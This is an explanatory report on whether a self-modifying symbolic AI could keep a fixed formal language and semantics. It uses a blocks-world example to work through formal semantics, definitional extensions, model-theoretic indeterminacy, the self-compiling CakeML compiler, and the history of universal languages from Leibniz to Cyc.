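# Can a self-modifying mind keep a fixed symbolic language and semantics?

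## Formal languages, their meanings, and systems that rewrite themselves

In symbolic artificial intelligence, people write knowledge as sentences of a formal language, and a program reasons by applying explicit rules to those sentences. Such a program may keep the language its designers gave it for as long as it runs. Would a program that kept getting better at thinking leave its language unchanged, or would it eventually rework the symbols and their meanings?

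In the note *infinitude spreads*, part of the LessWrong essay *An Advent of Thought*, Kaarel (2025) expects that a mind that goes on thinking better indefinitely would also want to rework its language indefinitely. Kaarel allows that someone could build an old-style symbolic program that never reworks its language. "Language" covers several things here, and a program could change one while keeping the rest, so it helps to separate the parts of a formal language first.

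Symbolic AI is based on the idea that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules. John McCarthy and colleagues speculated as much in a 1955 research proposal, quoted in Every's *seeing like a language model*. On their view, forming a generalisation means admitting a new word together with rules that connect it to the old ones. A neural network instead stores what it has learned in a large array of numbers, in which nobody can find a list of sentences.

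### Signature, grammar and proof

Logic teachers often use the blocks world, a table with a few toy blocks on it, and three blocks are enough here.

A formal language has a signature, which lists the symbols particular to that language and the number of arguments each one takes. The signature of the blocks language has two predicates, On, which takes two arguments, and Clear, which takes one, and three constants, a, b and c, which serve as names. Many languages also have function symbols, such as +, which combines the names 7 and 4 into the complex name 7 + 4. Languages of this type, which logicians call first-order, all share the same logical symbols: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then", ∀ for "for all", ∃ for "there is", the identity sign, variables such as x and y, and brackets.

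The grammar defines which strings of symbols count as formulas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives seven rules for building formulas, plus a closing clause that nothing else is a formula. A predicate followed by the right number of names or variables is a formula, so On(a, b) is one. Putting ¬ in front of a formula or joining two formulas with → gives another formula, and the rules can be applied again to the result. On(a) is not a formula, because On takes two arguments, and neither is Heavy(a), because Heavy is not in the signature.

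The brackets matter more than they seem to. "Block a is on b and b is on c or c is clear" has two readings in English:

(On(a, b) ∧ On(b, c)) ∨ Clear(c)

On(a, b) ∧ (On(b, c) ∨ Clear(c))

If all three blocks stand separately on the table, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. The encyclopedia entry proves that every formula of its language has exactly one such parse. This uniqueness is a large part of why people who want a machine to reason exactly have liked formal languages.

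Axioms are the sentences from which reasoning starts. Here are two:

∀x ∀y (On(x, y) → ¬Clear(y))

On(a, b)

In English, a block with something on it is not clear, and block a is on block b. Call the general sentence the covering axiom. An inference rule permits a reasoner to write down a new sentence once it has sentences of a certain shape. Universal elimination permits the step from a "for all" sentence to any of its instances, and modus ponens permits the step from "if P then Q" together with P to Q. With these rules a short proof goes through:

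1. ∀x ∀y (On(x, y) → ¬Clear(y)), an axiom.
2. On(a, b) → ¬Clear(b), from line 1, with a for x and b for y.
3. On(a, b), an axiom.
4. ¬Clear(b), from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

A proof is a finite list like this one, in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program can check a proof just by comparing the shapes of strings, without a camera, a robot arm or any other contact with blocks.

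### Interpretation and truth

The symbols have no connection to blocks until an interpretation supplies one. An interpretation specifies a domain, the collection of things under discussion, and assigns a member of the domain to each constant, a set of members to each one-place predicate, and a set of ordered pairs of members to each two-place predicate. The table below gives two interpretations of the same symbols. The first is the one the designers had in mind, for a tabletop where a red block sits on a green one and a blue one stands apart, and the second is quite different.

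| Symbol | Blocks | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | the red, green and blue blocks | 1, 2 and 3 |
| a | the red block | 3 |
| b | the green block | 2 |
| c | the blue block | 1 |
| On | the pair (red, green) | (3, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 1): "is greater than" |
| Clear | red and blue | 3: "is the largest" |

We can now check whether a sentence such as On(a, b) is true by replacing each name with its object and the predicate with its relation, then seeing whether the relation holds. Keller (2012) works through this calculation for a similar language in *Blocks World Logic*, a set of teaching slides. On(a, b) is true in the blocks interpretation because the pair (red, green) belongs to the set for On. The covering axiom is also true, because green, the only block with anything on it, is not in the set for Clear. An interpretation that makes a sentence true is called a model of that sentence.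 The blocks interpretation is a model of both axioms, and the proved conclusion, ¬Clear(b), is true in it.

That agreement follows from the soundness of first-order logic, which means that whatever a reasoner derives from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms. First-order logic is also complete, so any sentence true in every model of the axioms has a proof from them. Both columns of the table are models of the axioms, but Clear(c) is true of the blocks, where nothing sits on the blue one, and false of the numbers, where 1 is not the largest. By soundness, then, these axioms can neither prove nor refute Clear(c).

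The numbers column gives the blocks axioms what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls an "unintended model", an interpretation that makes a sentence true while misreading it. Since such a model exists, the axioms alone do not make On a word about blocks. *Individuals and Relations*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the usual answer for symbolic programs, which is that the meanings are in the user's head. The designer picks an intended interpretation and writes sentences that are true in it, the computer takes symbols in and puts symbols out, and the user reads the output according to the same interpretation.

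Logicians call the language under discussion the object language and the language in which they discuss it the metalanguage. On(a, b) belongs to the object language, while "the sentence On(a, b) is true in the blocks interpretation" belongs to the metalanguage, which here is English. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* reports that the logician Alfred Tarski wanted a metalanguage to contain a copy of the object language, so that it can express everything the object language can, and to be able to describe the object language's sentences and their syntax.

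A metalanguage can itself be formal. In *Logic Programming*, a Stanford lecture, Genesereth has a program treat the sentence "p and not q" as an object named and(p, not(q)). He then gives rules about such objects, such as that and(P, Q) is true if P and Q are both true. A program like this can store sentences about sentences. It would need some such ability to change its language for a reason, because it would have to describe the expressions it was about to replace.

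### New facts, new words and new meanings

Suppose someone lifts the red and green blocks together and sets them on the blue one. The program adds the sentence On(b, c) to its memory and uses the covering axiom to derive ¬Clear(c). Its beliefs have changed, but its signature and grammar are the same, and On still means that one block rests on top of another.

The set of pairs for On has grown from (red, green) alone to (red, green) and (green, blue), so by the definition above the new arrangement gives a new interpretation. In Keller's slides, too, the names of the blocks stay fixed while the relation for the "on" symbol varies from picture to picture. But the convention for getting from a picture to a set of pairs has not changed, and a pair is still included when its first block rests on top of its second. That convention is closer to what people ordinarily mean by the meaning of "on",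 and it is what the designers specified when they gave the language its semantics.

Now suppose the program needs to keep track of weight. The old language can't express it, since On and Clear could apply to exactly the same blocks whether the green one was cork or lead. So the designers, or the program itself, add a one-place predicate Heavy to the signature. Heavy(b), previously an ungrammatical string with no truth value, becomes a formula, and the interpretation has to assign Heavy a set of blocks. By a theorem in the encyclopedia's entry on classical logic, a sentence has the same truth value in any two interpretations that share a domain and interpret its symbols the same way, so the old sentences keep their truth values.

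Some new words add less to a language than Heavy does, because they can be defined in the old vocabulary and Heavy can't. Genesereth's lecture, for example, introduces "cluttered" for a block with something on top of it. The facts about On determine the facts about Cluttered, and anyone could replace the new word with its definition wherever it occurs.

Meanings can change without any visible change to the symbols. In the original arrangement, red is on green and blue is apart. Suppose On now comes to include leaning, and someone props the blue block, a long one, against the red block. The set for On then contains (blue, red) as well as (red, green). Nothing sits on top of the red block, so it is still Clear. On(c, a) and Clear(a) are therefore both true, and the covering axiom is false, although its wording has not changed. The program cannot detect this from the shapes of its sentences.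 Given On(c, a), it will still derive ¬Clear(a), and a robot arm under its control will not put anything on the red block, even though the top of that block is free. The program's rules of inference are still sound, because soundness guarantees true conclusions only when the axioms are true, and one of them no longer is. To fix this, someone would have to restrict the covering axiom or widen Clear to mean "with nothing on it or against it".

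In the textbook's picture, a change like this happens in the user's head. In a robot with a camera, it can also happen in the code that turns images into sentences such as On(a, b). If an engineer edited that code to count sideways contact as "on", the robot would produce On(a, b) in different situations, even though its axioms stayed the same. The same would be true if a program made the edit.

These distinctions can be hard to draw in practice. A program that drops the covering axiom may have changed its beliefs about blocks, or it may have started using Clear to mean something else, and the sentences left in its memory may not be enough to determine which.

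### Self-modification and successors

Self-modification is any change that a system makes to its own program, rules or representations. The blocks program might make a small change, such as deleting an axiom or trying its inference rules in a different order. It might add Heavy to its signature or alter the camera code. It might also write an entirely new program, with a different grammar and logic, to take over its work. A system can also change its goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers agents that can alter the rule they use to choose actions and the function they use to score outcomes.

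Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary programming languages such as Lisp and Python can treat pieces of a program as data, so a program can rewrite its own source code. They sort self-programming into levels. At level one, a system composes new programs from a fixed set of basic actions, as a blocks robot does when it plans using "pick up" and "put down". At level two, it also generates new basic actions. At level three, it changes the principles by which it does either of these things, which may mean replacing programs that its designers supplied. The levels cannot continue indefinitely, because some program has to carry out the changes, and the underlying hardware accepts only a fixed and usually small set of instructions. Thórisson and colleagues expect a system with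 more levels to be more flexible, but also less stable and harder to analyse.

For a system deciding what to do, building a successor is less different from changing itself than it may seem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which treats agents as parts of the world they act in, describes an agent's future self as just another part of its environment. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's blog, has an agent A consider an outcome that contains an agent B. B may be a new AI that A is thinking of designing, or A itself after some further observations. In either case, A should judge B's existence by how good its consequences are.

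A also has to judge more than a single decision. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) contrasts approving one judgement by a second agent with giving that agent general permission to act, which requires approving in advance every such judgement it might make. The same issues arise when a machine considers modifying its own source code, since it needs anything it proves afterwards to be true. The blocks program can check a given proof line by line, but to approve a successor it would have to accept proofs that nobody has written yet, some of which might contain words, like Heavy, that are not in its own signature.

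The leaning example shows that it matters little whether we call the result a modified program or a new one. Suppose the old program, while On still meant "on top of", correctly stored the sentence ¬On(c, a) for a blue block that was leaning on a red one. Any program that reads this record with the wider meaning of On will wrongly conclude that the blue block wasn't leaning on the red one, whether it is the old program after an overnight edit or a new one running on another machine. There is still one practical difference. As the Arbital page notes, an earlier version of a system can watch its successor at work and check that the changes function as intended. A program that overwrites itself without keeping a copy can't make this check.

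## What can be fixed in a language, and what would make it stable

A program can keep one part of its language while it replaces another. The table divides the blocks language into five parts and gives a possible change to each.

| Part | In the blocks program | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | a predicate stands before its names, as in On(a, b) | write (a On b) instead |
| Logical rules | from ¬¬P, infer P | drop this rule |
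| Signature | On, Clear, a, b, c | add Heavy |
| Interpretation | On stands for resting on top | let On cover leaning too |
| Role in reasoning | the robot checks Clear before it puts one block on another | the robot also uses Clear to pick blocks to paint |

A term's role in reasoning consists of which plans the program tests against sentences containing the term and which actions those sentences trigger. Two programs could share a grammar, a logic, a signature and an interpretation and still use Clear differently.

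Most programs also involve more than one language. The robot's planner may reason in On and Clear while the planner itself is written in Python, which in turn runs as machine instructions. A system's base language is the lowest-level language in which its designers wrote it, or in which someone finally checks its claims. Its working language is the set of concepts and the notation it reasons in. Similarly, Thórisson and colleagues note that a system has a fixed set of basic actions only relative to a virtual machine, meaning one chosen level of description. A compiler or interpreter adds a level whose basic actions differ from the hardware's, and a program on one level may be data on another. Anyone who says that a robot's language never changed therefore has to name a level, because Python may have stayed the same for years while the planner's vocabulary tripled.

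Thórisson and colleagues recommend such a combination. They argue that a system needs a predefined core of primitive concepts to model and rewrite its own parts, and that it will probably do better if the core is small and simple. They expect a successful system to build on that core by writing several hundred times as much code as its designers supplied. This does not settle whether one core could express everything such a system later needed.

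### Four senses of "stable"

People who call a language stable may mean different things. A language is unchanging if no part of it ever changes. It is robust if old records stay readable and keep their truth values when the system rewrites itself. It is reflectively stable if a system able to change it would choose to keep it. It is an end point if revision arrives at it and goes no further.

If an engineer burns the blocks program into a chip that nothing can rewrite, its language is unchanging. But if its towers keep toppling because it can't represent weight, the same program might well add Heavy if it had access to its own code, in which case the language is not reflectively stable. A program that adds the defined word Cluttered no longer has an unchanging language, but the language is robust because all its old records keep their meaning.

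A program can accidentally change a meaning that is reflectively stable, that is, one it chooses to keep. For example, it may decide to leave On alone, then speed up its camera code in a way that happens to count leaning blocks as stacked, which changes what On means.

A language reaches an end point only after it has been revised. A program might revise its vocabulary forty times, then stop because no further change improves the towers it builds. It might also stop because its memory is full, even though it would add more words if it had room. That end point is not reflectively stable. Even an end point that the program would leave unchanged may be temporary, because new materials, such as magnetic blocks, could lead it to revise its vocabulary again.

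Kaarel expects unending revision, which is a claim about whether a mind would choose to keep its language and whether its revisions would reach an end point. Kaarel grants that someone could build an old-style symbolic program, but this isn't a counterexample because it shows only that a language can stay unchanged.

### Conservative and definitional extensions

Some additions to a language leave everything already in it unchanged, and logicians have exact tests for this. Let T be a set of axioms in a language L. Adding new symbols to L gives a language L⁺, and adding axioms about those symbols to T gives a set T⁺.

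T⁺ is a conservative extension of T if T already proves every sentence of L that T⁺ proves. T⁺ may prove new theorems, but only ones that use the new symbols.

T⁺ is a definitional extension if it is conservative and the new symbols are eliminable. The new symbols are eliminable if, for every formula A of L⁺, there is a formula B of L such that T⁺ proves A ↔ B ("A if and only if B"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on definitions gives conservativeness and eliminability as the traditional requirements on any definition.

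Here is a definition of Tower from On and Clear:

∀x (Tower(x) ↔ (Clear(x) ∧ ∃y On(x, y)))

In English, x is the top of a tower if nothing is on it and it rests on another block. With red on green and blue standing apart, only the red block qualifies, since the blue one is clear but rests on no block. To eliminate Tower from a sentence, replace it with the right-hand side of the definition. "Some block tops a tower and is not on c" changes like this:

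∃y (Tower(y) ∧ ¬On(y, c))

∃y (Clear(y) ∧ ∃z On(y, z) ∧ ¬On(y, c))

The y inside the definition has to become a z here. Otherwise the middle part would read ∃y On(y, y), and the sentence would be about a block resting on itself.

The same replacement shows that the extension is conservative. Replacing every occurrence of Tower in a proof with its definition turns the axiom that introduced Tower into a sentence of the form ∀x (P ↔ P), which is true by logic alone. After some tidying, the result is a proof in the old language, and it has the same conclusion as the original if that conclusion did not mention Tower.

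If the designers add Heavy with no axioms, the extension is conservative, but Heavy is not eliminable, because it cannot be defined in the old vocabulary.

An innocent-looking definition can also fail to be conservative. Suppose the program introduces a name, d, for "the clear block":

∀x (d = x ↔ Clear(x))

It follows that exactly one block is clear. That claim does not mention d, the old axioms did not prove it, and it is false if the table has two clear blocks. The encyclopedia entry therefore requires a proof that exactly one thing fits the description before anyone defines a name with it. A program that defined names without this check would acquire false beliefs about blocks just by adding words.

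Whether a definition passes also depends on the language it is added to. The standard axioms of arithmetic let us define powers by recursion, with m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m, because a theorem of arithmetic turns these equations into an ordinary definition. We can also describe "x is somewhere above y" recursively (x is on y, or x is on something that is above y), but the blocks language doesn't allow us to turn this description into an ordinary definition, because no single formula in On and Clear expresses the relation for towers of every height.

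A program that adds Tower keeps its base language but expands its working language. The entry leaves open whether this counts as having the same language. It requires only that a definition let us eliminate the defined word from whole formulas, and the blocks language has no compound predicate that could replace the word Tower on its own. So a definition may add a new concept, even though every sentence containing it has the truth conditions of some old sentence.

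### Harder cases

Suppose the program adds the axiom ∀x ¬On(x, x), which means that no block is on itself. The old axioms did not prove this, so the extension is not conservative. But if On still means resting on top, the program has acquired a belief without changing the meaning of On. Sometimes it is less clear whether an axiom records a belief or a decision about meaning. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, discusses the set-theoretic axiom "V = L", which restricts sets to those that a certain step-by-step construction produces. Kurt Gödel put it forward in 1938 and briefly considered adding it to the accepted axioms as a kind of stipulation about meaning, but later came to think it false.

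Now suppose that the program starts to keep track of days and replaces On with a three-place predicate, as in OnDay(a, b, monday). The old records still say On(a, b), which does not mention a day. The program can define On(x, y) as OnDay(x, y, monday), and its Monday records are then safe. It can't leave the day open and let On(x, y) be equivalent to OnDay(x, y, t) for every t, because then any block that was on another on Monday is on it every day. The encyclopedia entry has a similar example from arithmetic, where defining "Gx" as "x is greater than y and less than 10" produces a contradiction. The extra argument also spreads to other predicates. If Clear does not get a day as well, the covering axiom becomes

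∀x ∀y ∀t (OnDay(x, y, t) → ¬Clear(y))

and a block that was covered on Monday can never be clear again.

A program can change its logic without changing any of its symbols. A classical program may write down Clear(c) ∨ ¬Clear(c) at any time. Intuitionist logicians, who explain the meaning of a sentence by what would count as a proof of it, accept an "or" only when they have a way to prove one side. The blocks axioms neither prove nor refute Clear(c), so an intuitionist successor could not accept the sentence from those axioms alone. As Putnam points out, intuitionists can get the classical connectives back by reinterpreting them, for instance by reading "P or Q" as "not both not-P and not-Q". The successor could therefore keep the old grammar, signature and theorems while changing the meaning of "or".

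The hardest case to pin down is a new use for an old word, as when the robot begins to use Clear to choose which blocks to paint. No axiom or rule has changed, so a test of conservativeness does not apply. If the designers' interpretation determines what Clear means, the language is the same as before. But Putnam also describes a view called procedural semantics, on which a program's understanding of its language consists entirely of its procedures for using it. On that view, the new use may well have changed the language.

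### Why fixing the axioms does not fix the meanings

Model theory, the branch of logic that studies interpretations, shows that freezing a program's axioms cannot fix its semantics if those axioms form a first-order theory with an infinite model.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* states the main results. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, first-order sentences that have an infinite model also have a countable one, whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. This assumes that the language has only countably many symbols, as any practical language does. By the upward version of the theorem, the same sentences also have models of larger infinite sizes. The sentences therefore don't determine how many things they are about.

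This has an odd consequence in set theory. The axioms imply that the real numbers cannot be listed, but if they have a model at all, they have a countable one, whose "real numbers" can be listed. Putnam explains that this is not a contradiction, because the theorem denies that a pairing of the real numbers with whole numbers exists, and inside the countable model "exists" covers only the relations that belong to the model. The pairing that lists the model's "real numbers" exists outside the model.

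Arithmetic also has unintended models. To show this, we can start with all the true first-order sentences about the natural numbers, then add a new constant k and the axioms k > 0, k > 1, k > 2 and so on. If this collection had no model, then by completeness we could prove a contradiction from it. A proof is finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms, for example some of those up to k > 1000. But everything the proof used would then be true of the ordinary numbers with k as 1001, so by soundness it could not lead to a contradiction. The whole collection therefore has a model, called nonstandard, in which k is larger than every ordinary number. Even if a designer gave a program every first-order truth of arithmetic, those truths would not rule out this model.

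Putnam extended the argument from numbers to language in general. He considered an ideal scientific theory, written in first-order logic, that is consistent, meets every standard scientists could set for a theory, and agrees with every observation. Because the theory is consistent, it has a model, by the completeness theorem. We can replace the members of this model that correspond to observable things with those things themselves, and adjust the predicates to match. The resulting model still satisfies the theory and agrees with all the observations. If nothing beyond theory and observation singles out the intended interpretation, this model is as good a candidate for it as any other, and the theory's words for unobservable things have no definite reference.

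PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* describes a simpler version, which reshuffles the objects so that "cat" applies to cherries and every other word shifts to compensate. The blocks language can be reshuffled too. Suppose a names the green block and b the red one, while c still names the blue one. Suppose also that On means "lies directly under" and Clear means "has nothing under it". When the red block is on the green one and the blue block is apart, every sentence has the same truth value as before.

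A natural objection is that the robot's camera produces On(a, b) when it detects one block on top of another, and that this causal connection gives On its meaning. Putnam replies that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", because the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like any other. According to PhilPapers, much of the later debate has been about whether this reply is legitimate. Critics say it begs the question, because they think the causal connection itself fixes what On refers to, whether or not anyone states a theory about it.

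The critics seem to have a good point about robots, since the cable from a camera is a physical connection and doesn't need interpreting as a sentence does. But a self-modifying robot can change its camera code. If causal connections fix the meanings, freezing the axioms is not enough. Someone would also have to freeze the connections, or at least ensure that each new version preserved them.

Putnam took the argument to refute the idea that a language with a complete use still needs an interpretation from elsewhere: "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can." He did not conclude that words refer to nothing in particular. On his alternative, understanding a language means having a network of procedures for verifying its sentences, and he allows the network to evolve. That makes the semantics of a self-improving program harder to keep fixed, because such a program would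 look for better ways of checking whether On(a, b) is true. It would then need some account of when a new procedure preserves the old meaning.

### The second-order reply

A stronger logic can rule out the nonstandard numbers. Second-order logic has variables for properties as well as for individual things, so it can state the principle of induction for all properties at once:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y + 1))) → ∀y X(y))

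If 0 has a property, and whenever a number has it the next number does too, then every number has it. Let X be the property of being reachable from 0 by adding 1 finitely many times. Zero has this property, and so does the number after any number that has it, so everything in the domain has it and k cannot be in the domain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019), this axiom characterises the natural numbers up to isomorphism, together with the axioms that 0 comes after no number and that different numbers have different successors. Logicians call such axioms categorical, meaning that any two models of them have the same structure and differ at most in which object occupies each place.

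But second-order logic has no complete proof system. All the truths of arithmetic follow from a short list of second-order axioms, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply yields all those truths. A program that works by deriving strings from strings can therefore use the second-order axioms, but it can't derive everything that follows from them.

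The reply also relies on a prior understanding of "all properties". Logicians usually explain the phrase in terms of sets, but the accepted axioms of set theory do not even settle how many subsets an infinite set has. If "all properties" may instead range over a more limited collection, as in the models introduced by the logician Leon Henkin, completeness holds again, and nonstandard numbers are possible again as a result. Putnam objects that the way second-order formulas are used does not rule out these Henkin models. *Second order logic or set theory* describes a partial remedy called internal categoricity, which extends the uniqueness results to Henkin models. Roughly, any two versions of the numbers within one such model have the same structure. But first-order set theory has this kind of uniqueness too, so internal categoricity gives second-order logic no special advantage.

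Even if a robot's axioms were fully categorical, they would not determine which way up its blocks are. The upside-down reading of On and Clear has the same structure as the intended one, so no axioms in either logic could separate the two.

### A compiler that compiled itself

Programming languages are an easier case, because their designers can define a program's meaning as its behaviour, which is what it reads and writes and whether it ever stops. The language CakeML is based on an older one, Standard ML. Its designers wrote its semantics in higher-order logic, which extends second-order logic, and did their proofs in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in that logic. A compiler translates source programs into machine code, and a verified compiler comes with a proof that the translation preserves their meaning. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues presented what was, to their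 knowledge, the first verified compiler to compile itself.

Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, describe how a later version did this. The compiler began as a mathematical function in HOL4. A tool translated the function into a CakeML program and proved that the program computed the same results. HOL4 then evaluated the compiler function on that program, using only logical inferences, to produce a theorem that specified the exact machine code. Together with the general proof that compilation preserves meaning, this theorem showed that the machine code correctly implemented the compiler. The translation took about nine hours and the evaluation took 24 to 30 hours.

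The guarantee allows compiled code to stop early with an out-of-memory error, but until then the code must behave exactly as the source semantics specifies. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a useless compiler whose output always ran out of memory at once would satisfy the theorem, and they rely on ordinary experiments to show that theirs does not do this. The proof also assumes that the machine starts in the right state, and it does not cover a small piece of assembly code that sets up that state.

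The team replaced much of the compiler's machinery between the two versions. The 2014 compiler used one intermediate language and a bytecode, and produced code for one type of processor. The 2019 compiler had 12 intermediate languages and produced code for five types. At each stage a proof connected the output to the semantics of the source language, so the team could replace the implementation without having to trust that programs still meant the same thing. This is a strong form of robustness, though it depends on higher-order logic, the language in which people state and check the proofs. It is not evidence of reflective stability, because the team made these decisions and the compiler did not.

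The source language also changed. By 2019 the designers had added several features, including strings, arrays and a way for programs to communicate with the outside world. CakeML's website now describes the core syntax and semantics as "quite stable". But in 2023 *Cakes That Bake Cakes*, by Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, reported the addition of Eval, a primitive that lets a running program compile new CakeML code and execute it. The new code can call the old code, and after each addition the parts fit together as if they had all been compiled at once. A CakeML program can now extend itself as it runs while the language it is written in stays fixed. However, a program could not have added Eval itself this way. People had to revise the semantics and update the existing proofs, in what Sewell and colleagues call an extensive project.

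## The search for one permanent language in logic and symbolic AI

For more than three centuries, people have hoped to design a language so well that it would never need a revision like the one that added Eval to CakeML. They differed in which part of the language they wanted to make permanent.

### Leibniz's alphabet of thought

The philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716) planned a universal characteristic, a written language whose signs would show which simpler concepts make up each complex one. He also planned a calculus ratiocinator, a method of drawing conclusions by calculating with those signs. Leibniz believed that all concepts are combinations of a limited stock of simple ones, and he wanted to fix this stock and its signs. Philosophers who disagreed could then settle the dispute by calculation, as accountants do. Corazzon's *Language as Calculus vs. Language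 as Universal Medium* takes this two-part project as a reference point for the later history.

In 1679 Leibniz tried using numbers as the signs for concepts. If animal is 2 and rational is 3, then man, defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. The sentence "every man is an animal" is then true because 2 divides 6. These numbers record only what a concept includes, so they can't show that no man is a stone. Leibniz soon switched to pairs of numbers, in which the second number records what the concept excludes.

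The English clergyman John Wilkins had published a complete language of a similar kind in 1668. He sorted the universe into forty categories and spelled each word according to its place in the scheme, so that "de" meant an element, "deb" fire and "deba" a flame. This built his beliefs about the world into the grammar. He classed whales as fish, so anyone who later decided that they are mammals would have had to respell the word, and every existing text that used it would have contained the old mistake.

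René Descartes warned in a 1629 letter that a language of this kind would depend on the true philosophy. Leibniz agreed in a note on the letter, but thought that people could set up the language before philosophy was perfect, and that it would grow as their knowledge grew.

### Frege's one universe

In 1879 the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published the *Begriffsschrift*, or "concept-script", a notation for writing proofs with no gaps or unstated assumptions. It introduced the quantifiers "for all" and "there is" in essentially their modern form. Frege wanted to fix the logical signs and the rules for using them, but specialists could add the vocabulary of their own sciences.

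Critics compared Frege's notation unfavourably with George Boole's algebra of logic. Frege replied that Boole's algebra was only a calculus ratiocinator, while his own notation was also a language. In *Logic as Calculus and Logic as Language*, the historian of logic van Heijenoort (1967) used this reply to distinguish two traditions. Logicians in Boole's tradition choose a universe of discourse and can change it at will, whereas Frege's quantifiers always range over everything there is.

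In the blocks language, for instance, the covering axiom began with "for all x and y", and the interpretation limited x and y to three blocks. Frege would have had to write the limit into the sentence:

∀x ∀y ((Block(x) ∧ Block(y)) → (On(x, y) → ¬Clear(y)))

Every function must also have a value for every object. Van Heijenoort points out that even the sum of the Moon and 1 must have a value, though it does not matter which.

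A language about everything cannot be discussed from outside it. Van Heijenoort observes that Frege never asked whether his axioms were consistent or complete, and that he taught his notation through "hints", relying on the reader to catch on. Some claims about the language could not be translated into it, such as "There are functions", although a reader who has learned the notation can see that it contains signs for functions.

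Frege's later system, which let any concept determine a collection, was inconsistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell asked Frege about the collection of all collections that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly if it wasn't. In *Principia Mathematica*, Russell and Alfred North Whitehead avoided the contradiction by sorting things into levels, called types, and letting each quantifier range over one level. On van Heijenoort's reading, this was still one fixed universe, divided into levels. The only way to test whether such a system was complete was to derive as much of accepted science in it as possible and see whether anything was left over.

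In 1915 Leopold Löwenheim went back to varying the domain and asked which formulas are valid in which domains. Frege had no reason to ask this, because he had only one domain. A formula is valid in a domain if it is true there under every interpretation of its predicates. Löwenheim showed that if a formula contains k one-place predicates and no others, and is valid in a domain of 2ᵏ objects, it is valid in every domain. With the two predicates Clear and Heavy, for example, objects come in at most four kinds: clear and heavy, clear and light, covered and heavy, covered and light. So if a formula with only these predicates has a counterexample in any domain, it has one in a domain of four objects.

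The two traditions merged in the 1920s. The interpretations in this report's first table, where On can be about blocks or numbers, come from the tradition of Boole and Löwenheim. Some later historians think van Heijenoort drew the contrast too sharply. *Jaakko Hintikka on Truth* cites Frege's preface, which presents the notation as a tool for specialised investigations and not as a replacement for ordinary language. *Logic as a Science and Logic as a Theory* argues that Frege and Russell could treat logic as a universal science and still study any particular formulation of it as a theory. Von Plato, in *Logic as Calculus and Logic as Language*, an essay that borrows van Heijenoort's title, also questions whether Frege and Russell were unable to ask about their systems from outside.

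The dispute matters for a self-modifying program because the program must be able to describe its language before it can have a reason to change it. A program that treats its language as one calculus among several can also compare it with the others.

### McCarthy, Newell and Simon, and Smith

Symbolic AI adopted logic's notation for a new purpose, representing what a program knows. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of a formal language and act on what it deduced from them. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of immediate consequences from what it already knows and anything people tell it. The language was meant to let people improve the program by telling it things, without having to know how it worked inside.

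In McCarthy's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport:

at(I, desk)

want(at(I, airport))

From these and some general sentences about walking and driving, the program should deduce that the first thing to do is walk to the car. But after the walk, at(I, desk) is false, and the predicate has no argument for the time. By 1963 McCarthy had added an argument for the situation, as in at(I, desk, s), the same change that turned On into OnDay. The 1959 paper already required that all but the most routine aspects of the program's behaviour be improvable, including the mechanism that made the improvements.

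In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first AI programs, stated the idea behind the field's practice as a hypothesis: "A physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action." They defined a physical symbol system as a machine that holds symbol structures and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy them. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be such a system. "Sufficient" means that people could organise any such system, if it were large enough, to show general intelligence. The hypothesis does not require the symbols to belong to a logical language or the stock of symbols to be permanent.

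In his 1982 doctoral thesis at MIT, Brian Cantwell Smith stated a narrower assumption, which he called the knowledge representation hypothesis. It holds that any mechanical intelligence will contain structural ingredients that meet two conditions. First, outside observers naturally take them to represent, in propositions, the knowledge that the whole process exhibits. Second, independently of what observers take them to mean, they play a formal but causal and essential role in producing the behaviour that shows this knowledge. The blocks program fits, since we read On(a, b) as a claim about blocks, while the program responds only to the shape of the string. The hypothesis would still be true of a program that replaced its whole vocabulary every night, provided that each new vocabulary met both conditions.

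### Cyc

Cyc is the largest attempt to write down common sense in a formal language. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 and led it until his death in 2023. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, describes it as an attempt to continue directly from Aristotle and Leibniz, using logic in roughly the form they used.

In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) argued that a program would need common sense before it could read, and would need to read before it could acquire common sense easily. For example, the pen in "The box is in the pen" is an enclosure, but in "The pen is in the box" it is probably for writing, and Lenat argued that statistics about words could not settle such cases. His solution was to write about a million axioms by hand, after which the program could begin to learn from text. Present-day language models handle sentences like the two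 about the pen without any hand-written axioms, so Lenat was wrong about what statistics could do.

Cyc's axioms covered things that nobody bothers to put in an encyclopedia. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. By 1995 Cyc had about 100,000 concepts and a million such axioms, the product of about a hundred person-years of work.

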